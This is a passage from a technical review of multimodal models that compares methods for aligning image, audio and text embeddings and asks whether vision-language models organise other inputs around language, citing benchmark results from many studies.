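It then uses a contrastive loss to train each encoder to match this average, which it recomputes for every batch. The score of modality i with the average is

fᵢ(xᵢ) · a = (1/M) Σₗ fᵢ(xᵢ) · fₗ(xₗ′)

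This sum includes every other modality, so sound and video influence each other directly. It also has a term for the similarity between each input and an altered copy of itself. Jeong and colleagues include that term because it helps an encoder keep details that no other modality shares.

The same term could also let the model lower its loss without aligning the modalities. With three modalities, an audio encoder that recognises only altered copies of the same sound gives the right average a lead of about a third over the wrong ones, even if the video and text embeddings are unrelated to the sound. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, a lead that large would bring the loss almost to zero.

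The team compared CentroBind with a method that uses a frozen text encoder as the centre. They used MUStARD, a sarcasm-detection dataset of 690 clips with video, audio and text.

| Right match ranked first (%) | Fixed text centre | CentroBind |
|---|---|---|
| Video to text | 44.6 | 48.3 |
| Audio to text | 7.7 | 23.3 |
| Text to video | 81.2 | 59.1 |
| Text to audio | 20.1 | 29.0 |
| Audio to video | 5.8 | 5.2 |
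| Video to audio | 5.1 | 5.4 |

CentroBind's moving centre hardly changed the two scores for matching audio and video, although it put the right match in the top ten a few points more often. One would expect it to help most there, because training with a fixed text centre never compares audio with video. The clearest gains were between text and audio, but searching for videos with text became much worse.

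CentroBind did much better at combining inputs. It was 74.5% accurate at finding a clip's text from the average of its video and audio embeddings, compared with 30.9% for the fixed centre. That average closely resembles the ones CentroBind trains on.

In another test without text, Jeong and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise 23 speakers from video embeddings and then gave it audio embeddings. It was right 32.6% of the time with CentroBind, 25.5% with the fixed text centre and 12.6% with UniBind. They suspect that UniBind's descriptions are too scattered to align the modalities.

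### Dependence that no pair reveals

Comparing every pair of modalities can still miss relationships that involve three or more at once. Saporta, Puli and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Contrasting with Symile* with two coin flips, a and b, and a third value c that is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Knowing one of the three values doesn't help predict either of the others, but a and c together determine b. When the team trained a model with a contrastive loss on all three pairs, it predicted b from a and c with 50% accuracy, no better than chance.

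Their method, Symile, scores three embeddings at once by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding up the products:

s(x, y, z) = Σ_d x_d y_d z_d

In the coin example, one-dimensional embeddings are enough. If 0 is embedded as 1 and 1 as −1, the product of the embeddings is 1 for every combination that can occur and −1 for every combination that can't.

The best possible score is log [ p(x,y,z) / (p(x) p(y) p(z)) ] plus a constant, a three-way version of the ratio that CLIP's loss estimates. Averaged over real examples, the logarithm is a quantity called total correlation. If X is a caption, Y a sound and Z a video, it equals

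I(X;Y) + I(X;Z) + I(Y;Z | X)

The last term is the information that sound and video share beyond what is in the caption. Symile's objective rewards capturing this information, while aligning each modality only to text does not. Symile uses each modality in turn as the anchor, and its negatives can combine a sound from one example with a video from another.

Symile can give three vectors a high score even when they aren't close together, so it doesn't create a shared space in the usual sense. Saporta and colleagues warn that Symile may need more data than pairwise training when pairs already contain all the relevant information.

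One test of Symile uses a dataset built so that aligning pairs of modalities isn't enough. Each example has a sentence spoken in one of several languages, a photograph, and a list with one word in each language. Only the word in the spoken language names the object in the photograph, so finding the right image requires both the sound and the text. With two languages, Symile found an image of the right class 93.9% of the time, compared with 47.3% for pairwise training. With ten languages, the figures were 88.2% and 9.4%. Symile still scored 90.6% on the two-language version when only an eighth of the training examples had all three modalities.

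Symile's gain over pairwise training was much smaller on a medical task without any text. The models received a heart recording and blood results from a hospital admission and had to pick the patient's later chest X-ray from ten candidates. Symile was right 43.5% of the time and pairwise training 38.7%. Pairwise training evidently captured most of what was predictable from this dataset of 11,622 admissions.

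### Training on many pairs

Another option is to keep ordinary contrastive losses and add more pairs. Vyas and colleagues did this at Meta with Perception Encoder Audiovisual. Each clip can have a caption of its sound, a caption of its picture and a caption of both. The model has separate encoders for audio and video, and a third network that combines their outputs. Pretraining uses eight kinds of pair:

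- audio with each of video, the audio caption and the audiovisual caption
- video with each of the audio caption, the video caption and the audiovisual caption
- combined audio and video with each of the audio caption and the audiovisual caption

Fine-tuning adds two more comparisons, in which audio plus a video caption must match the video, and video plus an audio caption must match the audio. Users can then search for music that suits a video by adding a few words about the music's mood. Because some embeddings combine two inputs before the comparison, the model can in principle also learn the kind of dependence in the coin example.

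Nine of the ten pairs include a caption, and the exception is audio with video. Most of the captions are machine-written. Two audio captioning models describe the sound, another model describes the video, and a language model merges the results, taking into account how well each audio caption matches the sound. In a later stage, a multimodal language model that uses an early version of the encoder produces improved captions.

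The gains extend beyond text queries to matching videos with sounds and music. On VGGSound, the largest version ranked the right sound first for 48.3% of videos, far more than ImageBind or LanguageBind. That score fell to 36.5% when fine-tuning excluded the benchmarks' training data. On Meta's internal test of matching music to videos, the large model scored 46.5%, while both older models scored below 3%.

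The model's size doesn't explain its lead over ImageBind. The smallest version has an audio encoder with about 90 million parameters, roughly as many as ImageBind's, and still beat it easily, scoring 35.4% on VGGSound and 77.4% on AudioCaps, though it trained on far more clips. The best evidence that the extra pairs help comes from an experiment in which Vyas and colleagues varied the pretraining pairs and got the best results with all eight. Most of those pairs involve captions, so removing the single centre made text part of more comparisons than before.

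## Do multimodal language models organise other inputs around language?

A multimodal language model can receive pictures or sounds, but it is usually trained only to predict words, so its output is language. This leaves open how the model represents a picture internally. It could keep its representations of images separate from those of text until the last few layers, or it could give a photograph of a dog much the same internal state as the word "dog".

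### A loss on text tokens alone

The usual design has three parts. An image encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors v₁ to vₘ. A projector, usually a linear layer or a small network, converts each one to the width that the language model uses for words, so that pᵢ = proj(vᵢ). The language model then receives a single sequence, in which e₁ to eₙ are ordinary word vectors:

[p₁ … pₘ, e₁ … eₙ]

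*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) writes the training loss as the captioning loss with an instruction in front. This loss covers only the caption or answer tokens, so the image positions and the instruction have no targets. Developers usually train the projector first, then the projector and language model together, sometimes with the image encoder as well.

As in captioning, text determines which visual details training rewards, but questions can cover details that captions leave out. For example, training on "What colour is the collar?" rewards the model for using the collar's colour, if the encoder has kept that information.

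### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that language models represent inputs with the same meaning similarly in their middle layers, whether the input is English, Chinese, code, an image or a sound. The name comes from a neuroscience theory in which one brain region combines information from regions specialised for functions such as sight and hearing. The researchers also propose that the dominant type of training data anchors the models' shared representations.

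To test the anchoring, they used a technique called the logit lens. It takes a hidden state h from a middle layer and applies the model's final word-prediction step to it, as if no layers remained:

softmax(O h)

where O contains an output vector for each token. When Llama-3 read Chinese text, its hidden states gave the English translation of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese word itself from about layer 17 to layer 31. In Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, the middle layers leaned towards Chinese even when the input was English. BLOOM, whose training data were more balanced, showed no clear preference. The anchor therefore seems to depend on the training data and not on anything special about English.

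The evidence for images is thinner. Wu and colleagues passed 1,000 photographs and their captions through the multimodal models LLaVA and Chameleon. Matching pairs had more similar hidden states than mismatched ones, although training had not directly rewarded that similarity. When LLaVA received plain red, green, blue or black images, the token nearest its hidden state was the right colour word in slightly over 20% of cases at the best layers. The audio model SALMONN showed a similar match between sounds and their labels.

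None of this tests whether images are anchored in language. For Chinese text, the logit lens could return either a Chinese or an English word. For an image, it can return only words, because the vocabulary contains no visual alternative. This is why Wu and colleagues left out the anchoring test for images and sounds.

An experiment with Chameleon showed that its later layers can use word vectors in place of visual ones. Researchers gave the model images with two colours and replaced the hidden states for one colour with a vector computed from colour words. At the best layers, the model named the substituted colour and still got the other one right in over 80% of 48 cases. The experiment used only four colours because Chameleon could not reliably recognise others.

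### Later tests of the hub

Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, looked for the hub in several models by making the image vectors bypass a block of layers and preventing the text from using those vectors there. Doing this in the first six layers preserved more than 90% of the benefit of having the image, whereas skipping just a few early layers for text made performance on language tasks collapse. For images, bypassing a block did the most damage around layer 8 in LLaVA, layer 12 in InternVL2 and layer 16 in LLaVA-OneVision.

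Training only the middle layers of LLaVA's language model (layers 6 to 16) also worked nearly as well as training all of them, reaching 98.9% of the model's usual performance. Training all the other layers instead reached 93.7%.

The same study has the most direct evidence of an asymmetry between text and images. Palacios and colleagues compared questions about an image with the same questions about a caption of that image. For each example, they found its nearest neighbour among the image prompts and checked how close that neighbour was among the caption prompts, then did the reverse. Instruction tuning, the stage that trains the model to answer questions about images, made the two sets of neighbours much more alike in the middle layers. In later layers, the caption neighbours predicted the image neighbours better than the reverse, most clearly in LLaVA-OneVision. Text therefore seems to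 remain the richer representation inside these models, even though an image holds more information than its caption. All of the models started from language models trained on text alone, which probably explains much of the difference.

Krojer and colleagues argue that the logit lens underestimates how closely images match language, because it compares middle layers with vectors meant for the last one. They instead compare each image patch with the hidden states of words in about three million captions. A word's hidden state depends on its sentence, so "stories" in "building with many stories" differs from "stories" in a sentence about books. They used GPT-5 to judge whether any of the five nearest words suited the patch or the rest of the image. On average across 15 models, 68% of patches had at least one such word, compared with 24% using the logit lens. In a November 2026 update, the team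 traced low scores in three models to a few text states that were nearest to most patches whatever the image showed. Rescaling the vectors raised those models' scores to roughly 50 to 80%.

When the patches entered the language model, they already resembled words from its middle layers, often layers 8 to 16, rather than the raw word vectors that normally enter there. This fits the finding by Palacios and colleagues that the model hardly needs its early layers to process images. The resemblance also held for DINOv2, which was trained without text.

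In nine of the 15 models, Krojer and colleagues froze the image encoder and the language model and trained only the projector, so training could only adapt the image representations to the language model. The comparison set also contained only text, so the method can show that a patch lies near a fitting word but not that it lies nearer to words than to other images.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) adds little evidence on this question. It found that LLaVA activated similar internal features when it defined a concept from text and when it described a picture of that concept. But the picture features were taken from LLaVA's written response, so the words it was writing could explain the overlap.

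Names also matter when models work with real photographs. Shahgir and colleagues also asked models to match parts of objects between two photographs. When Qwen3-VL-8B could reason in words, it was right 65.3% of the time for parts with common names, such as a bicycle pedal, and 47.9% for parts without them, such as the joint between two tubes of the frame. Comparing the model's internal features directly gave the right match 68.6% of the time for parts with common names and 61.6% for parts without them.

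Training directly on the matching task also helped with new kinds of shape. After Gemma 3 4B was fine-tuned on squiggles, its accuracy at matching mazes, which it had not trained on, rose from 28–37% to 81–99.9%, depending on how complex the mazes were.

### Tuning on text and testing on images

If images and sounds share a space with text inside the model, training on text alone should change their embeddings too. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Centric Omnimodal Representation Learning*, tested this with a method called LCO-Emb:

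1. Take the language model out of a multimodal model such as Qwen2.5-VL.
2. Train it with a contrastive loss on about 276,000 sets of three sentences. Each set has a statement, a sentence that follows from it (the match) and a sentence that contradicts it (a hard negative). Use LoRA, so that the weights change little.
3. Put the language model back, leaving the other encoders and the projector as they were.

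Before this training, the embeddings from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B were bunched together, so even unrelated inputs had a high cosine similarity. Afterwards the text embeddings had spread out, and so had those of images, audio and video.

The spreading is weak evidence of a common meaning. Every modality passes through the same layers, so removing a direction that all inputs share would spread them all out, whether or not a picture of a dog lies near the word "dog". Xiao and colleagues also used a more informative measure, the shared-neighbour measure from the work on separately trained models. Agreement between images and their captions rose after the text-only training in Qwen2.5-VL, and it was higher in the 7-billion-parameter version than in the 3-billion one both before and after that training.

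They then compared ways of tuning the larger version. The CLIP-style method used 800,000 image-caption pairs, and the other two used only text:

| Score, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Untuned | CLIP-style | Added linear layer | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual image search | 40.31 | 18.24 | 40.29 | 56.64 |
| Similarity of pictured sentences, English | 73.82 | 73.92 | 72.05 | 85.05 |
| Same, across two languages | 59.03 | 68.70 | 65.46 | 85.30 |
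| Same, within other languages | 68.56 | 65.41 | 70.88 | 83.48 |
| Document search | 28.82 | 44.89 | 35.69 | 67.49 |
| Linear probing | 46.96 | 38.93 | 52.96 | 53.91 |
| Average | 52.92 | 50.02 | 56.22 | 71.98 |
| GPU-hours | none | about 550 | about 8.8 | about 9.3 |

Updating all the language model's weights on the same text gave an average of 66.49. Xiao and colleagues think that larger changes disturb the alignment the model already has. They conclude that this alignment forms while the model learns to generate text from other inputs, and that contrastive training only makes it usable for comparing embeddings.

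### Seeing, or reading?

Four of the six tests use images of text. In three, the researchers render sentences as images and ask the model how similar their meanings are. In the fourth, the model searches for document pages. These four tests account for about 80% of the total gain from LoRA. Training on sentences that follow from or contradict each other directly teaches a model to judge similarity of meaning, so a model that can read the words in the images should improve. The result shows that printed words reach the same space as typed ones, but it shows much less about collars, faces or the layout of a room.

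Linear probing is the test that depends least on language. It trains a linear classifier on 16 images per class, where the classes are car models, bird species or countries, and the score rises by only seven points. Adding one linear layer produces most of that gain. A linear layer can't give a linear classifier information it couldn't already use, but it can rescale the vectors in a way that helps when there are few examples. The gain may therefore not come from better visual features.

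Even those seven points are uncertain, because the untuned scores for the 3-billion and 7-billion models match to within 0.01 in five of the six tests, including linear probing. Two models of different sizes are very unlikely to match that closely by chance, so some figures may have been copied from one row to the other. The smaller model's average rises from 51.49 to 66.28, so the overall improvement doesn't depend on the larger model's baseline.

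The poor result for CLIP-style tuning doesn't show the effect of images alone, because the two methods also trained on very different texts. The choice of text clearly matters, since linear probing reached 58.61 with a million sentence pairs that included translations into many languages and descriptions written to resemble captions, compared with 51.86 for the original sentences in the same experiment. Multilingual image search also improved, but scores for sentences and documents shown as images fell.

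After adding about 94,000 multimodal examples to LCO-Emb's training, Xiao and colleagues reported the best results at the time on a set of 51 image tasks, which included ordinary classification and retrieval. They used about 370,000 training examples, compared with 8 million for GME, an earlier model.

Xiao and colleagues didn't try the reverse experiment, which would tune the language model on images alone and test whether its text embeddings improve. This experiment would also be needed to show that language has a special place, because if the text embeddings improved just as much, the model would have a shared space without a linguistic centre.

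### A scaling law with an assumed step

Xiao and colleagues also found that models with better scores on generation tasks before the text-only tuning had better embeddings after it. They saw this for video, audio and text in images, and call it the Generation-Representation Scaling Law. That is little evidence for a law, since they list only five backbones and only two of those accept audio.

They support it with a bound on the contrastive loss that a tuned model can expect on new data:

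expected loss ≤ log N − I_P(X;Y) + ε_P + √( [KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ)] / 2n )

N is the number of candidates, and I_P(X;Y) is the information about the text Y that the pretrained model P captures from the input X. KL(Q‖P) measures how far tuning moved the model, n is the number of training examples, and the bound should hold with probability at least 1 − δ. A model with a lower generation loss captures more information, which lowers the bound. LoRA should help by keeping KL(Q‖P) small.

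The last term comes from a standard result about how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. The paper links generation to embeddings by assuming that the training loss after tuning is at most log N − I_P(X;Y) + ε_P, which it calls a hypothesis. In the analysis of CLIP's loss, log N minus the mutual information was a lower bound for any encoder. Here it becomes an upper bound once ε_P is added for whatever the tuning fails to achieve. Xiao and colleagues also assume that ε_P is smaller for better generators, which is close to the claim they want to explain. A model may be able to describe a picture without having a final vector that makes pictures easy to compare.

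Another difficulty is technical. The paper treats the pretrained model as a single point in the space of possible weights, so KL(Q‖P) becomes infinite as soon as tuning changes the weights, which makes the bound uninformative. A usable version would need a distribution spread around that point.

A more direct test is to improve a model's generation and see whether its embeddings improve too. Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B extra training in reading documents in Thai, Vietnamese, Malay and Lao, then applied the same text-only tuning. The model then had to use an English query to find the right page among 5,055. Extra training at low resolution made retrieval much worse. Higher resolution recovered part of the loss, and mixing in general image captions improved the results further. So generative training can help embeddings, but more of it doesn't reliably improve them.

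### Blurring the words and blurring the picture

In *The Cost of Language*, Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much models depend on fine detail in their hidden states. Using 2,000 photographs, they sorted hidden states into 256 clusters for each modality, then replaced each token's state with its cluster's centre, or centroid. This keeps the rough kind of token but discards whatever distinguishes it from others in the cluster. They tested seven models on six tasks from BLINK, a visual perception benchmark that includes judging depth, counting and spotting forged images.

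Replacing the text states lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on average, four times the 6.5-point drop from replacing the image states. Replacing the text states caused the larger drop in 37 of 42 combinations of model and task. Two models improved slightly when they lost the fine detail of the image.

Paruchuri and colleagues acknowledge that replacing the text disrupts the question, along with the instructions and answer options. On MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, the replacement lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 85.7% to 50.0%, which is chance. Even with a clear picture, anyone would have to guess if the question were unreadable. The researchers therefore describe the result as a measure of relative dependence, not as proof that language crowds out vision.

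They also replaced text at layer 12 and images at layer 16. In an exploratory test, replacing the image states lowered the score by 22 points at the encoder's output but by only 2 at layer 16. Palacios and colleagues found that text positions take up information from the image in the middle layers, so much of what the answer needs may already have moved there by layer 16. The small drop at that layer therefore doesn't mean that the model didn't use the image.

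The team used the replacement to adjust answers as well. They ran each question twice, once normally and once with blurred text, and computed

adjusted scores = normal scores + (normal scores − blurred-text scores)

With one fixed setting, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score by 3.3 points. Its score for judging visual similarity rose by 8.9 points, while its scores for depth and spatial relations each fell by about 2. But the formula amplifies whatever the exact wording contributes, so the gains are hardly evidence that the wording was interfering.

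### When image and text conflict

Giving a model an image and a passage of text that contradict each other tests more directly which one it follows. *Words or Vision* (2025) reports that models often followed the text, a tendency it calls "blind faith in text". Open models did so more than proprietary ones, and Claude Sonnet was the most robust of those tested.

The strength of the visual evidence also matters. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models with prompts that misstated the number of objects in an image. The models corrected the prompt less often when there were more objects. Large groups are harder to count, so the image probably gave weaker evidence against the number in the prompt.

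Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separate the strength of the evidence from the weight that a model puts on it. They gave four open models 2,765 questions, each with a passage supporting one answer and an image supporting another. They also blurred the images and replaced words in the passages to varying degrees. Their model of the choice is

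s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

Here s is the log odds of the text's answer over the image's answer. π₀ is the log odds when the model sees only the question, e_T is the change when it also sees the passage, and e_V is the change when it also sees the image instead of the passage. The weights β_T and β_V are fixed for each model and dataset.

This simple sum explained 80 to 86% of the variation in three models' preferences and 69% in Gemma 3's, including for combinations of blur and noise not used to fit the weights. A rule that follows whichever source is more decisive did much worse. The models therefore combine the two sources rather than just switching between them.

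With undamaged inputs, the passages provided 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the images. The passage states its answer outright, while the model has to work out what the image shows. Qwen3.5-4B illustrates how this can produce a preference for text in a model that gives images more weight:

| Dataset | Text evidence relative to image evidence | Weight on text relative to image | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
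| DocVQA | 1.44 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| VQAv2 | 2.03 | 0.56 | 1.14 |
| RealworldQA | 2.88 | 0.68 | 1.94 |

A product above 1 means the text has more influence than the image. The model tends to follow the image on scanned documents and the text on real-world scenes, although it gives images more weight in both. GLM-4.6V also gave images more weight on all three datasets. Gemma 3 weighted images and text about equally on two of the three, and Qwen2.5-VL gave text up to 1.45 times the weight of images. Following the text when it conflicts with the image is therefore poor evidence that a model is organised around language, unless the image's evidence was as clear as the text's.

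## Is the cause the objective, the captions or the architecture?

Published models rarely differ in only one way. SigLIP was trained on 45 billion image-text samples, while DINOv2 was trained on 1.9 billion samples drawn from 142 million curated images, without captions. If a language model answers questions better with SigLIP's features than with DINOv2's, the cause could be the captions, the loss, the number of samples or the choice of images. Comparing LanguageBind with ImageBind raises the same problem. A few experiments avoid it by changing one factor and holding the others as constant as possible.

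### Four objectives on equal budgets

In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained every part of their multimodal language models from scratch on common data. They first pretrained four copies of a 0.4-billion-parameter image encoder on the same web images, each with a different method: a contrastive loss, ordinary captioning (Cap), captioning with parallel prediction (CapPa), and an image-only method based on DINOv2's. They then connected each encoder to a new language model and trained the two together on plain text and captioned images. In a further model, the image encoder started this joint stage from random weights.

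Pretraining an encoder uses computing power that could have gone into joint training, so the team fixed the total for both stages. With a language model of 1.7 billion parameters, all the models did about equally well on 16 question-answering benchmarks when pretraining took 7.4% or 15% of the budget. When it took 60%, the pretrained encoders fell clearly behind the one that started from random weights. These are the results at 15%:

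| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy before joint training (%) | Average over 16 benchmarks (%) | Reading text and charts (%) | "Vision-centric" questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | none | 49.0 | 43.4 | 51.1 |
| Contrastive | 73.0 | 47.5 | 40.3 | 50.2 |
| Contrastive, frozen in joint training | 73.0 | 45.5 | 36.6 | 48.8 |
| Image-only | 61.5 | 49.3 | 39.8 | 55.5 |
| Cap | 72.0 | 48.3 | 39.8 | 53.3 |
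| CapPa | 69.6 | 47.2 | 40.1 | 50.1 |

The image-only encoder had the lowest ImageNet accuracy but ended with the highest average. With a language model of 4 billion parameters, the randomly initialized encoder scored highest, at 51.2%, ahead of image-only pretraining (48.1%), Cap (46.6%) and contrastive pretraining (46.5%). Pretraining took about 27% of the budget in that comparison, so the pretrained encoders had less joint training.

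Developers can often download a pretrained encoder for free, so the team also ran a test that did not count the compute used for pretraining. Increasing contrastive pretraining about sixfold raised the encoder's ImageNet accuracy from 80.4% to 84.4%, but the average on the question-answering benchmarks fell from 43.2% to 41.6%. An encoder that started from random weights and received the same joint training averaged 43.5%. All these encoders learned from the same pool of images, so a released encoder trained on other data could still help.

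Two encoders with the same average score may not be equally good at vision. The team tuned and tested a text-only model with blank images, and it still scored 28.0% on average and 43.5% on the "vision-centric" questions. A model trained with real images on the same budget scored 43.4% on average but only 45.6% on the vision-centric questions. Real images helped by far the most on text and charts, where they raised the score from 3.7% to 37.0%, so the average in runs of that size mostly measures reading. In the table's runs, which were more than four times longer, the image-only encoder beats the random start by 4.4 points on vision-centric questions but trails it by 3.6 points on reading.

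### Every encoder became a captioner

All these models used the same loss in joint training, which covered only text tokens. For an image followed by its caption, that is the captioning loss. The randomly initialized encoder is therefore a captioning encoder with an unusually large decoder, and the other encoders received the same kind of training after their own pretraining. The experiment shows that the first objective matters little when a long period of captioning follows it. It can't show how the objectives would compare without that period, because the contrastive encoder was the only one the team also tested frozen.

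The SugarCrepe results fit this reading. On captions with two objects swapped, Cap led the retrained CLIP by 18 points in the 2023 comparison. After joint training with a language model, Brown and colleagues' contrastive encoder scored 73.5% on that test and their Cap encoder 71.0%. Averaged over all the replacement and swap tests, every recipe with the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored between 78 and 80%. Either joint training improved the contrastive encoder's features, or much of Cap's earlier lead came from using a decoder to score the captions. With an unrelated image, accuracy was still about 65%, well above the 50% from guessing, so language alone accounts for a good part of these scores.

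### Architecture and the order of training

Changing the architecture had larger effects than changing the pretraining objective. Brown and colleagues removed the image encoder and fed image patches almost directly into the language model. At equal compute, the average score fell from 44.4% to 39.0%, and the score for reading text and charts fell from 38.2% to 25.2%.

The model without an encoder also had fewer parameters, so the team gave it another 0.4 billion in several ways:

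| Where the extra parameters went | Average over 16 benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| A separate image encoder | 44.4 |
| A wider or deeper language model, shared by words and images | 38.6 to 38.8 |
| First eight layers of the language model, for image tokens only | 45.0 |
| Last eight layers, for image tokens only | 35.1 |

Images evidently benefit from having their own parameters, provided these come early. A separate encoder is only one way to supply them.

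These results change the interpretation of *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, which credited the encoder's pretraining for its advantage on a digit-reading test. That comparison removed the pretraining and the dedicated parameters together. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, models with an encoder that had not been pretrained still read much better than models without an encoder. Pretraining may contribute in models that keep their encoder frozen, but at least some of the advantage can come from the architecture.

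The order of training mattered even more. The team kept the number of image-text examples fixed and varied when the model started training on them. Including images from the first step gave an average of 42.5%, while training on text alone for the first quarter, half or three quarters gave 34.4 to 35.1%. Most multimodal language models start as fully trained text models, so some of their reliance on language may come from that earlier text-only training rather than from the loss.

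### The same images with and without captions

Joint training exposes every encoder to captions, so it can't show what captions contribute to pretraining. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, avoided this problem by freezing their encoders. They trained CLIP models on 2 billion image-text pairs and DINOv2-style models on the same images without the text. They then connected each frozen encoder to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, tuned the language model to answer questions, and tested it on the 16 benchmarks that Brown and colleagues later used.

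| Encoder parameters | Average, image-only (%) | Average, CLIP (%) | Text and charts, image-only (%) | Text and charts, CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 49.0 | 52.3 | 23.3 | 36.5 |
| 3 billion | 51.7 | 53.2 | 28.3 | 36.8 |
| 5 billion | 52.8 | 52.5 | 30.2 | 34.9 |
| 7 billion | 53.9 | 53.0 | 31.4 | 35.3 |

CLIP hardly improves with size, while the image-only encoders improve steadily and overtake it at 5 billion parameters. With captions, an encoder of 1 billion parameters does about as well as an image-only encoder four or five times its size. Training the largest image-only encoder on 8 billion samples instead of 2 billion raised its average to 55.2% and its score on text and charts to 39.4%, which closed the gap with a CLIP model of the same size.

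Earlier image-only encoders probably looked weak because of both their data and their size. Encoders that Fan and colleagues trained only on ImageNet scored about 46% at every size. But web images didn't help much without a larger model. At about a billion parameters, their web-trained encoder scored almost the same as the published DINOv2 encoder, which scored 49.3% at the same image resolution.

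Choosing images that contain writing had a larger effect. The team used a small multimodal language model to pick out images of charts, tables and documents, which made up 1.3% of the total. They then trained a 2-billion-parameter image-only encoder on those images alone, repeating them to reach 2 billion samples. The encoder's score on text and charts rose from 26.8% to 40.4%, compared with 36.1% for CLIP trained on the full data, but its score on general questions fell by 2.1 points. The comparison doesn't quite show that training without captions works better, because nobody trained CLIP on the selected images, and the model that selected them had itself learned from language.

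The team suggests that image-only encoders grow more similar to language models as they train on more images. They used the shared-neighbour measure from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which can favour models with wider vectors. This bias may affect their comparison of encoder sizes but not the clearest increase in similarity, which came from training an encoder of fixed size on more samples.

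As with DINOv2, text served as a channel here without filtering what the image encoder learned.

### Connecting an encoder with one linear layer

In an earlier study, *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2023) gave language a more important role. They froze an image encoder and GPT-J, a text-only language model with 6 billion parameters. They then used captioned photographs to train only a linear layer, which turns the encoder's output into input vectors for GPT-J. If this works, the image features already have a structure that the language model can use.

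"Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space" compares three image encoders. BEiT was trained to predict hidden parts of images without any labels, NF-ResNet to classify images by ImageNet's labels, and CLIP to match images with full captions. Given pictures of 50 kinds of animal, GPT-J's captions named the right one 13% of the time with BEiT, 43% with NF-ResNet and 59% with CLIP. BEiT's features still carried something useful, since an untrained encoder scored 0.4%. When the captions named the wrong animal, that animal was about as closely related to the right one with BEiT as with the other two encoders. So BEiT conveyed roughly what the animal was like, but not which word applied to it.

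The three encoders also differed in training data, architecture and the number of vectors they passed to the language model (196 for BEiT, 2 for NF-ResNet and 144 for CLIP). A version of BEiT with additional training on class labels gives a cleaner comparison, because it used the same architecture and images as the original. On CIDEr, a measure of how well captions match those written by people, it scored 51.0 on COCO, compared with 22.3 for the original BEiT and 54.9 for CLIP. Training on named categories, without sentences, was therefore enough to gain most of CLIP's advantage over BEiT, although the additional training itself may also have helped.

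Merullo and colleagues also trained linear classifiers directly on the image features, and the classifiers using BEiT's features were generally worse at fine distinctions than those using features from the other two encoders. Some of the missing information was therefore already hard to extract from BEiT's features before they were passed to GPT-J.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. One study connected frozen models with a single linear layer, which tests how easily a language model can use the visual features as they are. Fan and colleagues tuned the language model on millions of examples, which tests how much it can learn to extract from the features. They also used far larger encoders and more varied images. Language supervision makes visual categories easier to connect to words, most of all in small encoders, but a language model can learn to use features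 formed without that supervision.

### Changing only the captions

Schrodi and colleagues tested the effect of captions by shortening those in the CC12M dataset. Lai, Saveris and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Large-Scale Image-Caption Data in Pre-training Multimodal Foundation Models*, instead compared web alt-text with captions from a model they had tuned to write in several styles. The model's short captions have 10 to 15 tokens and contain about 2.5 separate statements each, while its descriptive captions have 40 to 60 tokens and contain about eight.

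They trained CLIP models with the same architecture on the same collection of 300 million images:

| Training captions | Zero-shot ImageNet (%) | Right caption ranked first, COCO (%) | Right image ranked first, COCO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-text | 65.7 | 54.2 | 37.0 |
| Short | 49.1 | 57.0 | 35.2 |
| Descriptive | 27.3 | 52.3 | 29.0 |
| Short and alt-text | 66.6 | 66.7 | 48.1 |
| Descriptive and alt-text | 66.2 | 65.8 | 46.1 |

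More detailed captions made zero-shot classification far worse. With the loss, images and architecture fixed, changing the text changed accuracy by almost 40 points.

Most of that loss came from a poorer match between the image embeddings and the embeddings of short prompts such as "a photo of a dog". The image features could still distinguish the classes. When Lai and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the image embeddings, the model with descriptive captions reached 75.7% on ImageNet, not far below the 78.3% of the model with alt-text. They suspect that part of the problem is the difference in length between the prompts and the training captions. Alt-text also names a wider range of things. A machine caption that says "a small brown dog" instead of naming the breed would be accurate, but it wouldn't help a model learn ImageNet's many dog breeds.

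The results show that captions affect the text side of the shared space, and that zero-shot accuracy can fall sharply while the image encoder remains nearly as good. But the classifier test can't show whether descriptive captions preserved more detail, because ImageNet labels identify only the main object.

Training on a mix of alt-text and machine captions worked better than training on merged captions, which were machine captions that included details from the alt-text. The best results came when 40 to 50% of the captions were alt-text. A model trained on the merged captions reached only 39.0% on ImageNet.

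Lai and colleagues conclude that multimodal language models, unlike CLIP, work better with detailed captions, but the evidence is mixed. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model tuned to follow instructions, the longest captions, usually over 100 tokens, gave the best average score (58.7%). Short captions gave 57.9%, alt-text 57.6%, and medium-length descriptive captions 56.3%. If more detail improved results, the descriptive captions should have come second.

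Brown and colleagues tested the effect of replacing alt-text with machine captions at two stages. In CapPa's pretraining, the replacement raised the final average only from 33.2% to 33.9%. In joint training, with a language model of about 1 billion parameters and an encoder that started from random weights, it raised the average from 29.4% to 32.9% in a short run, but only from 35.5% to 36.3% in one twice as long. A model without an encoder still gained 3.7 points in the longer run. The value of better captions therefore depends on the architecture and the length of training.

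### Replacing the picture with a description

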